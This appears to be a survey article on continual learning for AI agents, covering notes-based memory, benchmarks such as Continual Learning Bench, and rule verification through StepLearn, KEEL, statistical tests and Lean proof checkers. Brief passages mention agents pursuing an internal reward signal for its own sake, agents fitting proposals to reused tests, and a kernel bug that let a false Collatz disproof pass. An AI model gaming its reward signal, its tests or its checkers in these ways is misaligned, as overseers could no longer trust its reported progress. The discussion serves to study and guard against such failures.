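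A developer can repeat its tests after each update, as the company behind Cursor does for its coding model, but this is harder when every customer's agent learns separately. With 1,000 customers and daily updates, the developer would have to test 1,000 different models each day. Tests also miss rare faults. If a model misbehaves in one answer out of 1,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing the problem.

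Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge a conflict between adaptability and control. They suggest that people should be able to audit System M and restrict what it does. They also warn that an agent that learns from internal signals, such as curiosity, may come to pursue the signal for its own sake, much as animals can become addicted. For example, an agent meant to buy equipment might seek out surprising events instead if it trains on whatever surprises it.

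No test before release can cover everything an agent will later learn, but developers can keep old versions, limit how much may change between tests, and undo an update that goes wrong. Undoing an update is easier when the new knowledge is stored in a separate file than when training has mixed it into the weights.

### Is continual learning a bottleneck?

Researchers disagree about how much these gaps hold AI back. Dupoux and colleagues (March 2026) consider autonomous learning a core capability for any reliable system in the real world. They think its absence may partly explain why AI is difficult to put to use, because real situations keep changing and always include cases that the training data lacked. They expect fully autonomous learning of broad scope to take decades. To support their view that the field needs a new direction, they mention Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, two prominent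 developers of large models, as suggesting that returns from ever larger models may be diminishing. Even if those returns are diminishing, that alone doesn't show that learning after release is the solution.

The LessWrong series on continual learning, also from 2026, is more moderate. It treats continual learning as a matter of degree and says that major advances in AI may not require a breakthrough in it. But it also notes that language-model agents gather far more research experience than any person does and still haven't turned it into the skill of an experienced researcher. According to the series, some kinds of learning will probably need weight updates, but leading systems have not widely adopted them because simple versions damage existing abilities.

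Progress during 2026 supports the moderate position. Dupoux and colleagues listed the concern that present models cannot learn anything beyond current human knowledge without interacting with the world. AI systems have since proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, without the kind of autonomous learning the paper proposes. Developers also keep releasing new models, each trained on newer data and built using lessons from the last one, so the field as a whole goes on learning, with engineers in the role of System M.

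New model releases help least with knowledge that is local, private or recent. A better model will probably interpret the supplier's e-mail more accurately and flag a possible forgery sooner. But it cannot provide this supplier's return limit, or the reason the company inspects deliveries on day 25, unless the agent has stored that information and can retrieve it. The lack of lasting learning remains a large obstacle for an agent that works for years in one company, though it has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than many expected in mathematics, where a problem can be stated in full in the context window.

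## Learning outside the weights, and how well it works

An agent can also learn while its model's weights stay fixed, for instance by keeping a notes file. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning inside and outside the weights with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θₙ stands for the weights after n updates, and sₙ for everything the agent keeps outside them, such as notes, records and programs. The update procedure, U, combines both with new experience, eₙ. When the weights are fixed, the agent learns only by changing s.

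*CLIN* (2023) presented an early agent of this kind. The agent worked on tasks in a simulated world, such as growing a plant, and updated a written memory after each attempt. On new types of task, the memory raised its first-attempt score by 13 points, and further updates added 7 more.

### Five ways to keep a lesson

Suppose somebody asks the purchasing agent what a monitor cost. The agent looks up the price in the order database and answers $24,900. A colleague explains that the database stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, so the monitor cost $249. The agent will need this lesson again months later, when somebody asks about headsets.

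The simplest design keeps the whole history in the context window. The wrong answer and the correction stay word for word, so the model can read both when the question about headsets arrives. But the history grows with every task. If each task adds 5,000 tokens, the model has 195,000 tokens of history to read before the 40th task. Reading the history once per task adds up to 3.9 million tokens over the 40 tasks. When the window is full, the software has to cut or summarise the oldest part, and a summary such as "user corrected a price" leaves out the mention of cents.

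A larger window may not help. In *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026), models worked through up to 40 coding tasks in one session. With a window of 200,000 tokens and automatic summaries, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as when each task began in a fresh session. With a window of a million tokens, which held a nearly complete record of the session instead of a summary, GPT-5.4 lost 4.3 percentage points, Opus lost 7.1, and the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 15.1.

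A notepad replaces the history with notes that the model rewrites as it works. After the correction, the model might add "Electronics prices are in cents", and the software shows the model its notes at the start of each later step. The notes take few tokens, but the model may not write the lesson down, or may write only "Prices are in cents" and then report a $200 chair as costing $2. It may also drop the line in any later rewrite. If the line has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving 40 rewrites is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

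Other systems store separate facts and retrieve only those that seem relevant. Mem0, for example, extracts facts at each step and later looks up the ones that most closely match the task. The lesson about cents then helps only if the system both extracts it and finds it again. The question "What did we spend on headsets?" doesn't mention cents, units or databases. If the system retrieves ten facts and the store holds a dozen about headsets, it may not retrieve the one about cents.

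ACE is one system that uses a playbook, a collection of strategies that the model updates after each task. The lesson might become "Check the unit before adding up prices", which is more general than the original fact and could also prevent a mix-up between grams and kilograms. But if the entry leaves out which prices are in cents, the agent has to find this out again every time. The model can also draw the wrong lesson, for instance that the database is unreliable.

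The agent can also save the lesson as a skill, such as a program that adds up spending and divides electronics prices by 100, so that later it only has to find the program and run it. But the program will still divide by 100 after the company converts the database to dollars. In one of Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks with the limit still in place. Across 1,574 runs, those that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything. The limit may not explain the whole difference, since the agents chose which kind of script to write.

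### Dividing knowledge between memory and weights

An agent that can both write notes and train its model has to choose where to store each lesson. A note takes effect at once, can include its source, and is easy to delete, but the model has to read it every time. A playbook of 20,000 tokens, read at the start of 1,000 tasks a day, adds 20 million tokens a day. Knowledge in the weights adds no text for the model to read, but each update risks damaging other knowledge and makes earlier safety tests less reliable.

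Facts that are local, change often or need a source belong in external memory. The weights suit general skills that the agent uses constantly and that are hard to put into words. For example, a supplier's return limit should be a note, while the habit of checking units before adding up prices could go into the weights.

Froger and colleagues tested a division of this kind. They trained a model with 30 billion weights to work in long sessions, without trying to teach it the facts of any particular session. Each training example began with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work. The model then completed six more tasks, and the reward for each also depended on the results of later ones. All the training tasks were personal-assistant work with e-mail, calendars and contacts. On coding tasks, which were not part of the training, the model's score fell 6.0 points when the tasks shared a session,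 compared with 21.9 points for a model trained on the same data one task at a time. The first model also tested its code more than twice as often, so it had apparently learned a general habit of checking.

A lesson can also move from memory to the weights. The self-distillation method described earlier trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context. An agent's notes could replace the document, which would leave the agent with one copy of the lesson in its notes and another in its weights. If the return limit later changes to 21 days, correcting the note is not enough, because the model may still answer 14 whenever the software fails to retrieve the note.

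In current products, developers decide most of this in advance. According to *Continual Learning Exam*, systems such as Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex follow predefined procedures for memory and skills, and the agent can choose what to keep and reuse within those procedures.

### Continual Learning Bench

A memory design is useful only if it improves later work. Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure that improvement because they reset the agent after every task. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) contains six series of related problems. Each series has a hidden structure that an agent can discover from experience but could not know from its training. Two or three experts in each field reviewed the problems for realism.

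| Series | Length | What the agent can discover | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a database | 40 questions | Cryptic names, units and links between tables | A migration after question 20 |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs | Where the code and the tests are | A different program after bug 9 |
| Mapping radio transmitters | 90 scans | All the transmitters, including silent ones | New transmitters appear in two later stages |
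| Estimating survival from a fictional disease | 20 data sets | Factors that matter in every study | Each of five studies has its own variables and biases |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates by product and city | The agent sees a different store's data each year |

Like the purchasing agent's database, this one stores electronics prices in cents and other prices in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. An agent that needs nine queries to learn the database's layout and then answers correctly scores 0.4, while one that remembers the layout and needs only three scores 0.8.

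After question 20, a migration changes the database. For instance, a new column holds the current electronics prices, but the old column remains. An agent that relies on what it learned earlier can still query the old column without an error, but the answer will be out of date. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explains that the model is told about the migration and finds out when its answers are wrong. It still has to work out which of its old beliefs are still true.

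#### The gain formula

A high score alone doesn't show learning, because a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps whatever it has stored, and in the stateless run it starts afresh for every problem. The normalised gain is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}_{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}_{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}_{\text{stateless}}}$$

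where r̄ is the average score in each run and r_max is the highest average score possible. If a system scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1.0, the gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25. Experience has brought the system a quarter of the way from its starting point to a perfect score.

The gain alone does not show how useful a system is. A weak system that improves from 0.10 to 0.40 has a gain of 0.33, while a strong one that improves from 0.70 to 0.76 has a gain of only 0.20 but is still far more useful. The team therefore also reports a normalised reward, which measures every system from the same starting point, the score of GPT-5.4 without memory.

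#### Results

The team tested twelve combinations of model and memory design. These are seven of them, with the cost of one run through all six series:

| Memory design | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.50 |
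| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Retrieved facts (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the full history, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced the highest reward and the highest gain. ACE, the playbook system, cost more than any other system and gained only 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems. It did outperform ACE and the notepads, but not clearly Mem0, which gained as much as the full history with the same model at the same cost. The margin of error for these two gains is 6 to 9 points. The figures on the public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, differ slightly from the paper's, and Mem0 leads there by 22.4% to 18.9%.

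The averages also hide large differences between the series. With Sonnet, the notepad had the highest gain of any system in sales forecasting. In poker, the model won 317 big blinds (the unit of betting) with no memory but only 115 with the notepad. In the survival studies, hardly any system learned anything.

*Grounding Agent Memory* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a memory system on the database questions. A second agent reviews each finished task and its grade, and only this agent may write to the memory. In one version, it can also run read-only queries before saving anything, for example to look up the price of a chair and see whether the rule about cents applies there too. GPT-5.4 answered 39% of the questions correctly without memory, 61% with the full history, 70% with the reviewed memory and 73% with the extra queries. The differences between the last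 three are within the margin of error. However, the agent answering the questions read 1.7 million tokens in the version with extra queries, compared with 5.4 million with the full history, not counting the second agent's work.

#### Stability, plasticity and old beliefs

Asawa and colleagues also split the total gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after each change, when the agent has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on all the other problems, where the agent already has some experience of the new situation. The notepad with Sonnet had the most stability, while the full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and the full history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability.

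Stability here means using old knowledge in a new situation, not retaining an old skill. The stability score also depends on very few problems. In the database series, only questions 1 and 21 count, and the agent has no experience yet at question 1, so the score depends on a single question in each run.

A common failure was that systems held on to early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, Asawa suggests that a model may be confident in what it has already written to a file and have more trouble revising it. Asawa offered this as an intuition, and the team hasn't tested it.

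Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the sales series, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and predicted flat sales of about 228 a year. A round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years, although its overall score had only moved from 0.945 to 0.936. In the survival series, an agent dismissed 28 of the 36 patient groups as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimates, although earlier studies had contained relevant evidence.

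The benchmark has not yet tested any system that updates its weights. Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from external memory, but believes learning in the weights will matter more in the long run.

### Other tests of learning across tasks

Whether memory appears to help depends on what the tasks have in common. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and reasoning. The first was built so that solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks would be useful later, while the second had no such guarantee. Memory designs differed clearly in how well they supported new learning on the first kind. On the second, the designs were hard to tell apart, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse.

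The tasks an agent gets at work may be unrelated, so Froger and colleagues used existing benchmarks, whose tasks weren't designed for learning. When agents did multiple tasks in the same session, they wrote 20% to 60% less text per task and explored less. DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points on average, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed close to their usual scores. However, reliability fell even where the average barely changed. GPT-5.4's average on the coding tasks fell by only 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

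*Continual Learning Exam* has a more realistic setting but measures learning less directly. It contains 120 series of five professional assignments each, and the agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the series. The benchmark's developers take this as a sign that continual learning is difficult for current agents, but without a comparison with a reset agent, the scores can't separate learning from general ability. An agent that learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete about 25% of the series. Giving agents feedback and a second attempt after a failure raised the pass rate by a median of 5.3 points, though some of that gain may come just from trying again.

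*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Five agents worked on sequences of three to five machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its session and files, while another started afresh on each problem. The team measured the quality of the final solution and the average quality of the best solution so far over the 30 minutes. An agent that finds a solution worth 0.8 and never improves on it scores 0.64 on the second measure if it finds the solution after 6 minutes, and 0.40 if it takes 15.

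Experience improved this second score for all five agents, by 3.0 to 21.3 points. But its benefit to the best solution found so far shrank from 24 points after a quarter of the time to about 1 point at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 had clearly better final solutions, by 7.6 points, while the other four agents changed by less than a point. Experience mostly helped the agents reach a first working solution sooner or start with a better one. It did not generally make them better at improving that solution. The team ran most comparisons only once, so small differences between agents mean little.

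### Results from newer models

Snorkel AI's leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems. None uses a model from Anthropic's Fable series or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, so the 25.4% gain describes models from early 2026 and may understate what the best agents can do now. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that saved notes improved the model's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as they improved Claude Opus 4.8's. This suggests that newer models make better use of their own notes, but the evidence comes from a single game.

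Stronger models may also gain less from memory. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.9 without memory, compared with 70.3 for Sonnet 4.6, and experience did not improve its final solutions. The memory system tested by Suresh and colleagues also helped Claude Opus 4.7 less than Sonnet 4.6 on a version of the database series without the migration. The model's strength should matter less for local knowledge, such as which of a company's prices are in cents.

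Without instructions, newer models can still save the wrong things. In *Told what to keep, they keep it*, Foma (2026) describes Continual-ARC, a test in which small visual puzzles return later with new inputs. Three agents used GPT-6 Luna. One of them loaded its saved skills almost every time a puzzle returned, but the skills contained general advice and barely reduced its effort. When the agents were told to save one working program per puzzle, they avoided between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved, so they were able to use what they had saved.

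Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", a process that organises what Claude has stored and corrects mistakes. Suresh and colleagues classify it as a method that uses existing records and feedback. Such a method can detect that two notes give different units for the same price, but it may be unable to determine which note is right unless the records show it.

### Short sequences and unchecked beliefs

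The series in Continual Learning Bench have between 12 and 120 problems. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 linked tasks in each of five fields, and *MetaClaw* (2026) spreads 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. A purchasing agent that handles 50 orders a day would pass 120 on its third day. If each order added 5,000 tokens to its history, it would fill a window of a million tokens in four days. The full history did well in tests that ended before its length became a serious problem. Finding ten relevant facts is also much easier in a store of 200 than in one of 200,000. In the talk published by Snorkel AI, Asawa says that people learn over hundreds or thousands of tasks and asks whether plain context would get worse over that many tasks.

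A gain also doesn't show whether the agent's beliefs are true. Suppose an agent stores nine correct facts that each raise its average score by 0.02, and one false one that lowers it by 0.03. Its score rises by 0.15, from 0.40 to 0.55, so it has the same gain of 0.25 as in the earlier example, and the false belief can't be detected from that number. If no question in the test depended on the false belief, the belief wouldn't lower the score at all. The contact scripts show how easily a test can miss an error. A script that stops at 130 contacts gives the right result for anyone with fewer, and the runs that used such scripts still succeeded more than three-quarters of the time.

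Some of the gain may not come from the content of the notes. Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents written lessons from either earlier tasks in the same series or an unrelated series. Compared with no lessons, both kinds improved the final solutions of Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by similar amounts. For Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, lessons from the same series led to better first solutions than unrelated lessons did, but slowed the search that followed.

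Researchers could test an agent's beliefs directly by comparing each entry in its memory with the database, which is much easier with notes than with weights. They know the right answers in a benchmark, but an agent at work often isn't told whether it is right. It may not find out that a stored return limit is wrong until the supplier refuses to take the goods back.

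## Checking new knowledge by predicting and testing

Sutton (2001), one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued that to be autonomous, an AI has to verify its own knowledge rather than rely on people to keep it correct.

### Grounded and verifiable knowledge

Sutton pointed out that adding a piece of knowledge is much easier than adding a way to test it. A robot can plan with the rule "to get to the lunchroom, go down one floor". To test the rule, it needs working routines for finding the stairs, getting past closed doors and recognising the lunchroom. It also needs a separate check that it has arrived, because carrying out a procedure doesn't show that it succeeded.

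Knowledge is grounded if it connects to what the agent senses and does. It is verifiable if the agent can also find out, without help, whether it is right. A robot with a visual chair detector has grounded knowledge of chairs. But if the detector mistakes a cardboard box for a chair, the robot never learns of the error unless a person points it out. If the robot can try to sit on the box and measure whether that worked, it can use the box's collapse as evidence to improve the detector. Because the test is whether the robot can sit, it will end up with a detector for things it can sit on, including tree stumps, which may or may not be what its designers meant by "chair".

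Sutton contrasted this with projects such as CYC, in which people build and maintain a huge database of facts. A present-day agent's notes file resembles both. The agent writes the entries, but an entry such as "returns within 14 days" comes with no test, so a person still has to notice when it is wrong.

### StepLearn: predictions before evidence

StepLearn attaches a test to every lesson. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, designed it for language-model agents whose weights stay fixed. A lesson goes through five stages:

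1. Hypothesis. After an action with a notable result, such as an error or a new page, a small second model may write a rule. The rule has a condition, some advice and a predicted effect. One rule from a shopping site advised clicking the account link to reach the account page. It predicted that the web address would change and the task would move forward, and an error would count against it.
2. Immediate use. The agent can follow the rule from its next step until the end of the current attempt, or episode. A copy goes into a store of candidates that the agent cannot see.
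3. Frozen prediction. In a later episode the agent chooses an action of the kind the rule covers. Before the action runs, the software fixes the rule's prediction so that nothing can alter it afterwards.
4. Verdict. Ordinary program code compares the prediction with what happened and records support, contradiction or no clear result. Episodes that helped to produce the rule don't count, since a rule written to explain an event will naturally fit it. Each later episode counts once at most.
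5. Promotion. The rule enters the lasting store if

$$n^+ \ge m \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{n^+}{n} \ge \rho$$

where n is the number of episodes with a clear verdict and n⁺ is the number that supported the rule. The team set m to 2 and ρ to 0.67. Two successes and no failures are enough. Two successes and one failure are not, because 2/3 is slightly below 0.67, but a third success would then promote the rule.

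Zhao and colleagues tested StepLearn on 155 tasks on copies of websites (WebArena-Lite) and 134 household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld). The agents attempted every task five times. EvoTest, the strongest competing method, revises the agent's configuration between episodes. The table gives average success over all attempts. Its last three rows each show StepLearn with one part removed.

| Version | Web, GPT-5-mini | Household, GPT-5-mini | Web, Qwen3.5 | Household, Qwen3.5 |
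|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning between episodes | 46.5% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 66.4% |
| EvoTest | 55.6% | 71.3% | 55.6% | 83.9% |
| StepLearn | 59.9% | 84.0% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| Rules written only after each episode | 56.6% | 81.6% | 49.8% | 86.9% |
| No use of a rule before promotion | 56.8% | 81.8% | 51.2% | 87.2% |
| No removal of unhelpful rules | 57.0% | 76.4% | 52.0% | 84.2% |

StepLearn did best in all four settings, and quick learning mattered most on the web tasks. On the household tasks, performance fell most when the agent kept unhelpful rules. Without the safeguard against such rules, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, which suggests that some rules passed the promotion test and then did harm.

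None of these variants removes the promotion test itself, so the results don't show how much worse, if at all, the agent would have done by permanently trusting every new rule. On the web tasks, the agent could also look up examples from its earlier successes, and those examples never went through the test.

### False promotions

A rule can make three correct predictions by chance. If m = 3, a rule whose prediction comes true half the time has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance of passing its first three tests. If an agent proposes 1,000 such rules, about 125 will be promoted after three tests. If ρ is 0.67, a rule with one failure can still be promoted on its fourth test, which brings the total to just over 310. StepLearn's actual settings are looser and would promote about 250 of the 1,000 rules by the second test and 375 by the fourth.

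The share of useless rules in the lasting store depends on how many useful ones the agent finds. If it also proposes 100 useful rules whose predictions come true 90% of the time, about 73 of them will pass three tests in a row. The store would then hold 198 rules, 63% of them useless. Requiring ten successes in a row would let in only about one useless rule, but it would also reject about 65 of the 100 useful ones, and many rules would never apply often enough to be tested ten times.

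StepLearn's handling of delayed results can also favour a rule. If a prediction is still open when an episode ends, the software counts a successful task as support for the rule. It counts a failed task against the rule only if the agent was also stuck in a loop. Suppose 60 of 100 such episodes succeed, and the software detects a loop in 20 of the 40 failures. It then records 60 successes out of 80, or 75%, which is above the threshold even though the agent failed 40% of the time.

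Statisticians have ways to limit such errors. According to *PACE* (2026), earlier self-improving agents accepted changes based on a measured score, without treating acceptance as a statistical decision. *PACE* uses tests that remain valid no matter when the agent stops testing. One kind works like a series of bets. To test a rule, the agent starts with 1 unit of play money and, before each test, bets 60% of its money on the rule's prediction at even odds. Success multiplies the money by 1.6 and failure multiplies it by 0.4. The agent promotes the rule only if the money reaches 20 units, which seven straight successes are enough to achieve. If a rule is right half the time, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The agent will therefore promote no more than about 5% of useless rules, however long it keeps testing.

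Testing 1,000 useless rules at a 5% error rate would still produce about 50 mistakes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) therefore gives each successive accepted change a smaller share of one overall error budget. If the shares were 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, their total would never exceed 5%, so the chance of even one false promotion would stay below 5%. But later changes need much stronger evidence. In the betting scheme, the tenth change would need 22 successes in a row.

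Reusing the same test questions is also risky because each decision to accept or reject a change reveals something about them, so an agent can gradually fit its proposals to the test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) links repeated use of fixed benchmarks to wrongly accepted changes and worse results in deployment. Its method, REUSE, divides the error budget among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible sequences, so each sequence gets a very small share of the budget.

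### Whether the rule made the difference

A rule can be useless even if its predictions always come true. For example, clicking a link on a shopping site nearly always opens a new page. If an agent tested the rule "read the whole page before clicking a link" by predicting that the address would then change, the rule would pass repeatedly because of the click.

StepLearn cannot rule this out. Its software matches rules to actions by context and type of action, and doesn't check whether the agent did what the rule advised. The agent cannot see a candidate rule during testing. A rule's good record therefore shows only that the predicted effect usually follows that kind of action, not that the advice helps. Zhao and colleagues leave this question to future work.

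The agent could answer it in the same way as the earlier question about "urgent" orders, by seeing the rule in only half the cases, chosen at random. A similar success rate in both halves would mean that the rule made little difference. StepLearn's software can hide rules at random, but the team switched this off for the reported results. Such trials need a lot of data. The agent would need about 350 attempts in each half to detect an increase in success rate from 60% to 70% with reasonable reliability.

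### KEEL: one verdict for each check

When a task has many parts, a single pass-or-fail judgment doesn't show which actions were correct. An agent might calculate a monthly spending report correctly but save it under the wrong name. Judging the attempt as a whole would mean either discarding the correct calculation or keeping the naming error.

*Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes KEEL, a system developed largely at Microsoft that uses a separate verdict for each check. After every task, a language model called the Analyzer compares the checks that passed and failed with the record of what the agent did. KEEL turns successful behaviour into skills and failures into lessons. A skill is made up of individual claims, each citing the checks and actions it is based on.

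Most claims start as provisional, so the agent can already use them. A claim about a calculation starts as a hidden draft if the evidence for it is thin, and becomes provisional when a second task supports it. If the agent later uses a provisional claim and the relevant checks pass, the claim becomes confirmed. KEEL hides the claim from the agent if there is direct evidence against it. Unlike StepLearn's evidence, KEEL's comes from actual use, because the agent has the claim when it acts. But KEEL has no matching attempt without the claim, so it can't rule out that the checks would have passed anyway.

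Fan and colleagues tested KEEL on SkillFlow, a benchmark with 166 tasks in 20 families. Within each family the tasks get harder, and the agent attempts each one once. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 44.0% of the tasks with no memory carried between tasks, 53.6% with the benchmark's own way of saving skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. The gains were much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol (6.0 points) and GPT-5.4 (4.2 points).

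The timing of the gains is evidence that the agents were learning. On the first task in each family, when there was nothing to remember, KEEL did no better than the benchmark's own method. On the second to eighth tasks, it was 6.2 points ahead of that method and 11.9 points ahead of having no memory. Most of Opus's improvement came from the lessons it drew from failures, which alone brought it to 63.9%, compared with 59.0% for skills alone. The gap between lessons alone and the full system is only three tasks, so it could easily be due to chance.

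With the weaker model Claude Haiku 4.5, KEEL lowered the pass rate from 37.3% to 28.9%. A program can reliably report that a check failed, but the Analyzer relies on a model's judgement to work out why. A weak model may draw the wrong conclusion or be unable to use the extra text. KEEL also raised the estimated cost per task with Opus from $0.19 to $0.80.

### New ability or more practice

An agent can also train its weights on attempts that have passed a check. Schröder (2026), in *Continuous Learning from Executable Environments*, studied this in two settings where a computer can run a model's output. Schröder's system generates practice tasks, lets models attempt them, trains a small set of added weights on the verified results, and repeats the cycle.

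In the first setting, a model with 4 billion weights predicted what short programs in the language Lua would print. Running a program reveals the right answer even when the model got it wrong, so the model could learn from its mistakes without any other source of answers. In the second setting, the task was to edit files with typed commands in the text editor Vim. An automatic check shows only whether an edit is right, so there is nothing to learn from until someone produces a correct edit. A larger model wrote the tasks from Vim's manual and supplied most of the solutions.

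Schröder separated three results that a single score would mix up: whether a model improves at new tasks of the kind it practised, whether the improvement carries over to an independent examination, and whether the model keeps what it learned earlier. No part of the training system read the examination tasks.

The first two results differed greatly. In Vim, the model trained on all the verified solutions passed 62.5% of its attempts at new tasks from the system's own generator, up from 11.2% before training. On the human-written examination, its pass rate rose from 0% to 1.8%. Training on the best choice of material raised the examination pass rate to 3.5%, while the larger model passed 62.25%. An agent that measured its progress only on its own practice tasks would have greatly overestimated what it had learned.

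Still, the small gain on the examination was real. A control model trained on the same solutions, but with each one paired with the wrong request, passed none of its 1,200 attempts. On 228 easier exercises, also written by hand, training on the material that had given the 3.5% result raised a model's pass rate from 15% to 41% of attempts.

In Lua, examination accuracy rose from 5.05% to 13.24% over four rounds. The first round added 5.07 points and the last added 0.28. The gains in the third and fourth rounds were too small to distinguish from chance. On types of program that had not appeared in an earlier examination, accuracy rose from 1.4% to 4.6%. On types that had appeared, which were easier for the model from the start, it rose from 7.8% to 19.6%.

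It is unclear whether repeating the cycle in Vim helps beyond the first round. Later models scored 1.2 to 6.1 points higher than their predecessors on practice tasks. In the first round, a tenth to a fifth of the practice gain carried over to the examination. At that rate, the later models would gain 0.1 to 1.3 points on the examination, but an examination with 100 tasks can reliably detect only differences of 2.8 points or more. Schröder calculates that detecting gains this small would require at least 720 tasks. A continual learner makes many small improvements, so its examination may have to be much larger than its developers expect.

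### Proof checkers

All these tests cover a limited number of cases, and a false rule can pass many of them. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. An agent that promoted rules after 40 straight successes would have stored the false rule that this formula always gives a prime.

A proof checker is the strongest verifier available to an autonomous learner, because a proof covers every case and a computer can check it. In Lean, the most widely used language for writing such proofs, mathematicians or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in full detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the kernel works correctly, a false statement cannot pass unless the basic assumptions of mathematics contradict each other. The agent can submit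 a million bad proofs and the kernel will reject them all, whereas in the statistical tests each additional useless rule added another chance of promoting one by mistake.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, shows how far such checking can go. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof with 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct. It followed four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics:

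- The formal statement has to match the conjecture. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did.
- The code has to prove that exact statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
- The proof has to be valid. Several separately written kernels accepted it.

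The first criterion was unusually easy to meet. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the formal statement entered Mathlib well before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. StepLearn freezes its predictions for much the same reason. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

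Several kernels were necessary because any one of them can contain a mistake. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof relied on a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of a second kernel also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers published a fix one hour after they received a minimal example.

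If the kernel has a bug, repeated attempts become dangerous again, because an agent that tries enough unusual proofs might come across it. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that no AI agent seems to have exploited such a bug without being told to, but AI had become very good at finding them.

The response was to prove that the checkers work. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) presents con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof assumes that standard set theory contains no contradiction. A fault in the software that turns the kernel into a running program could still cause errors, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, since the same fault is very unlikely to affect both versions. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

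### What a library of checked theorems guarantees

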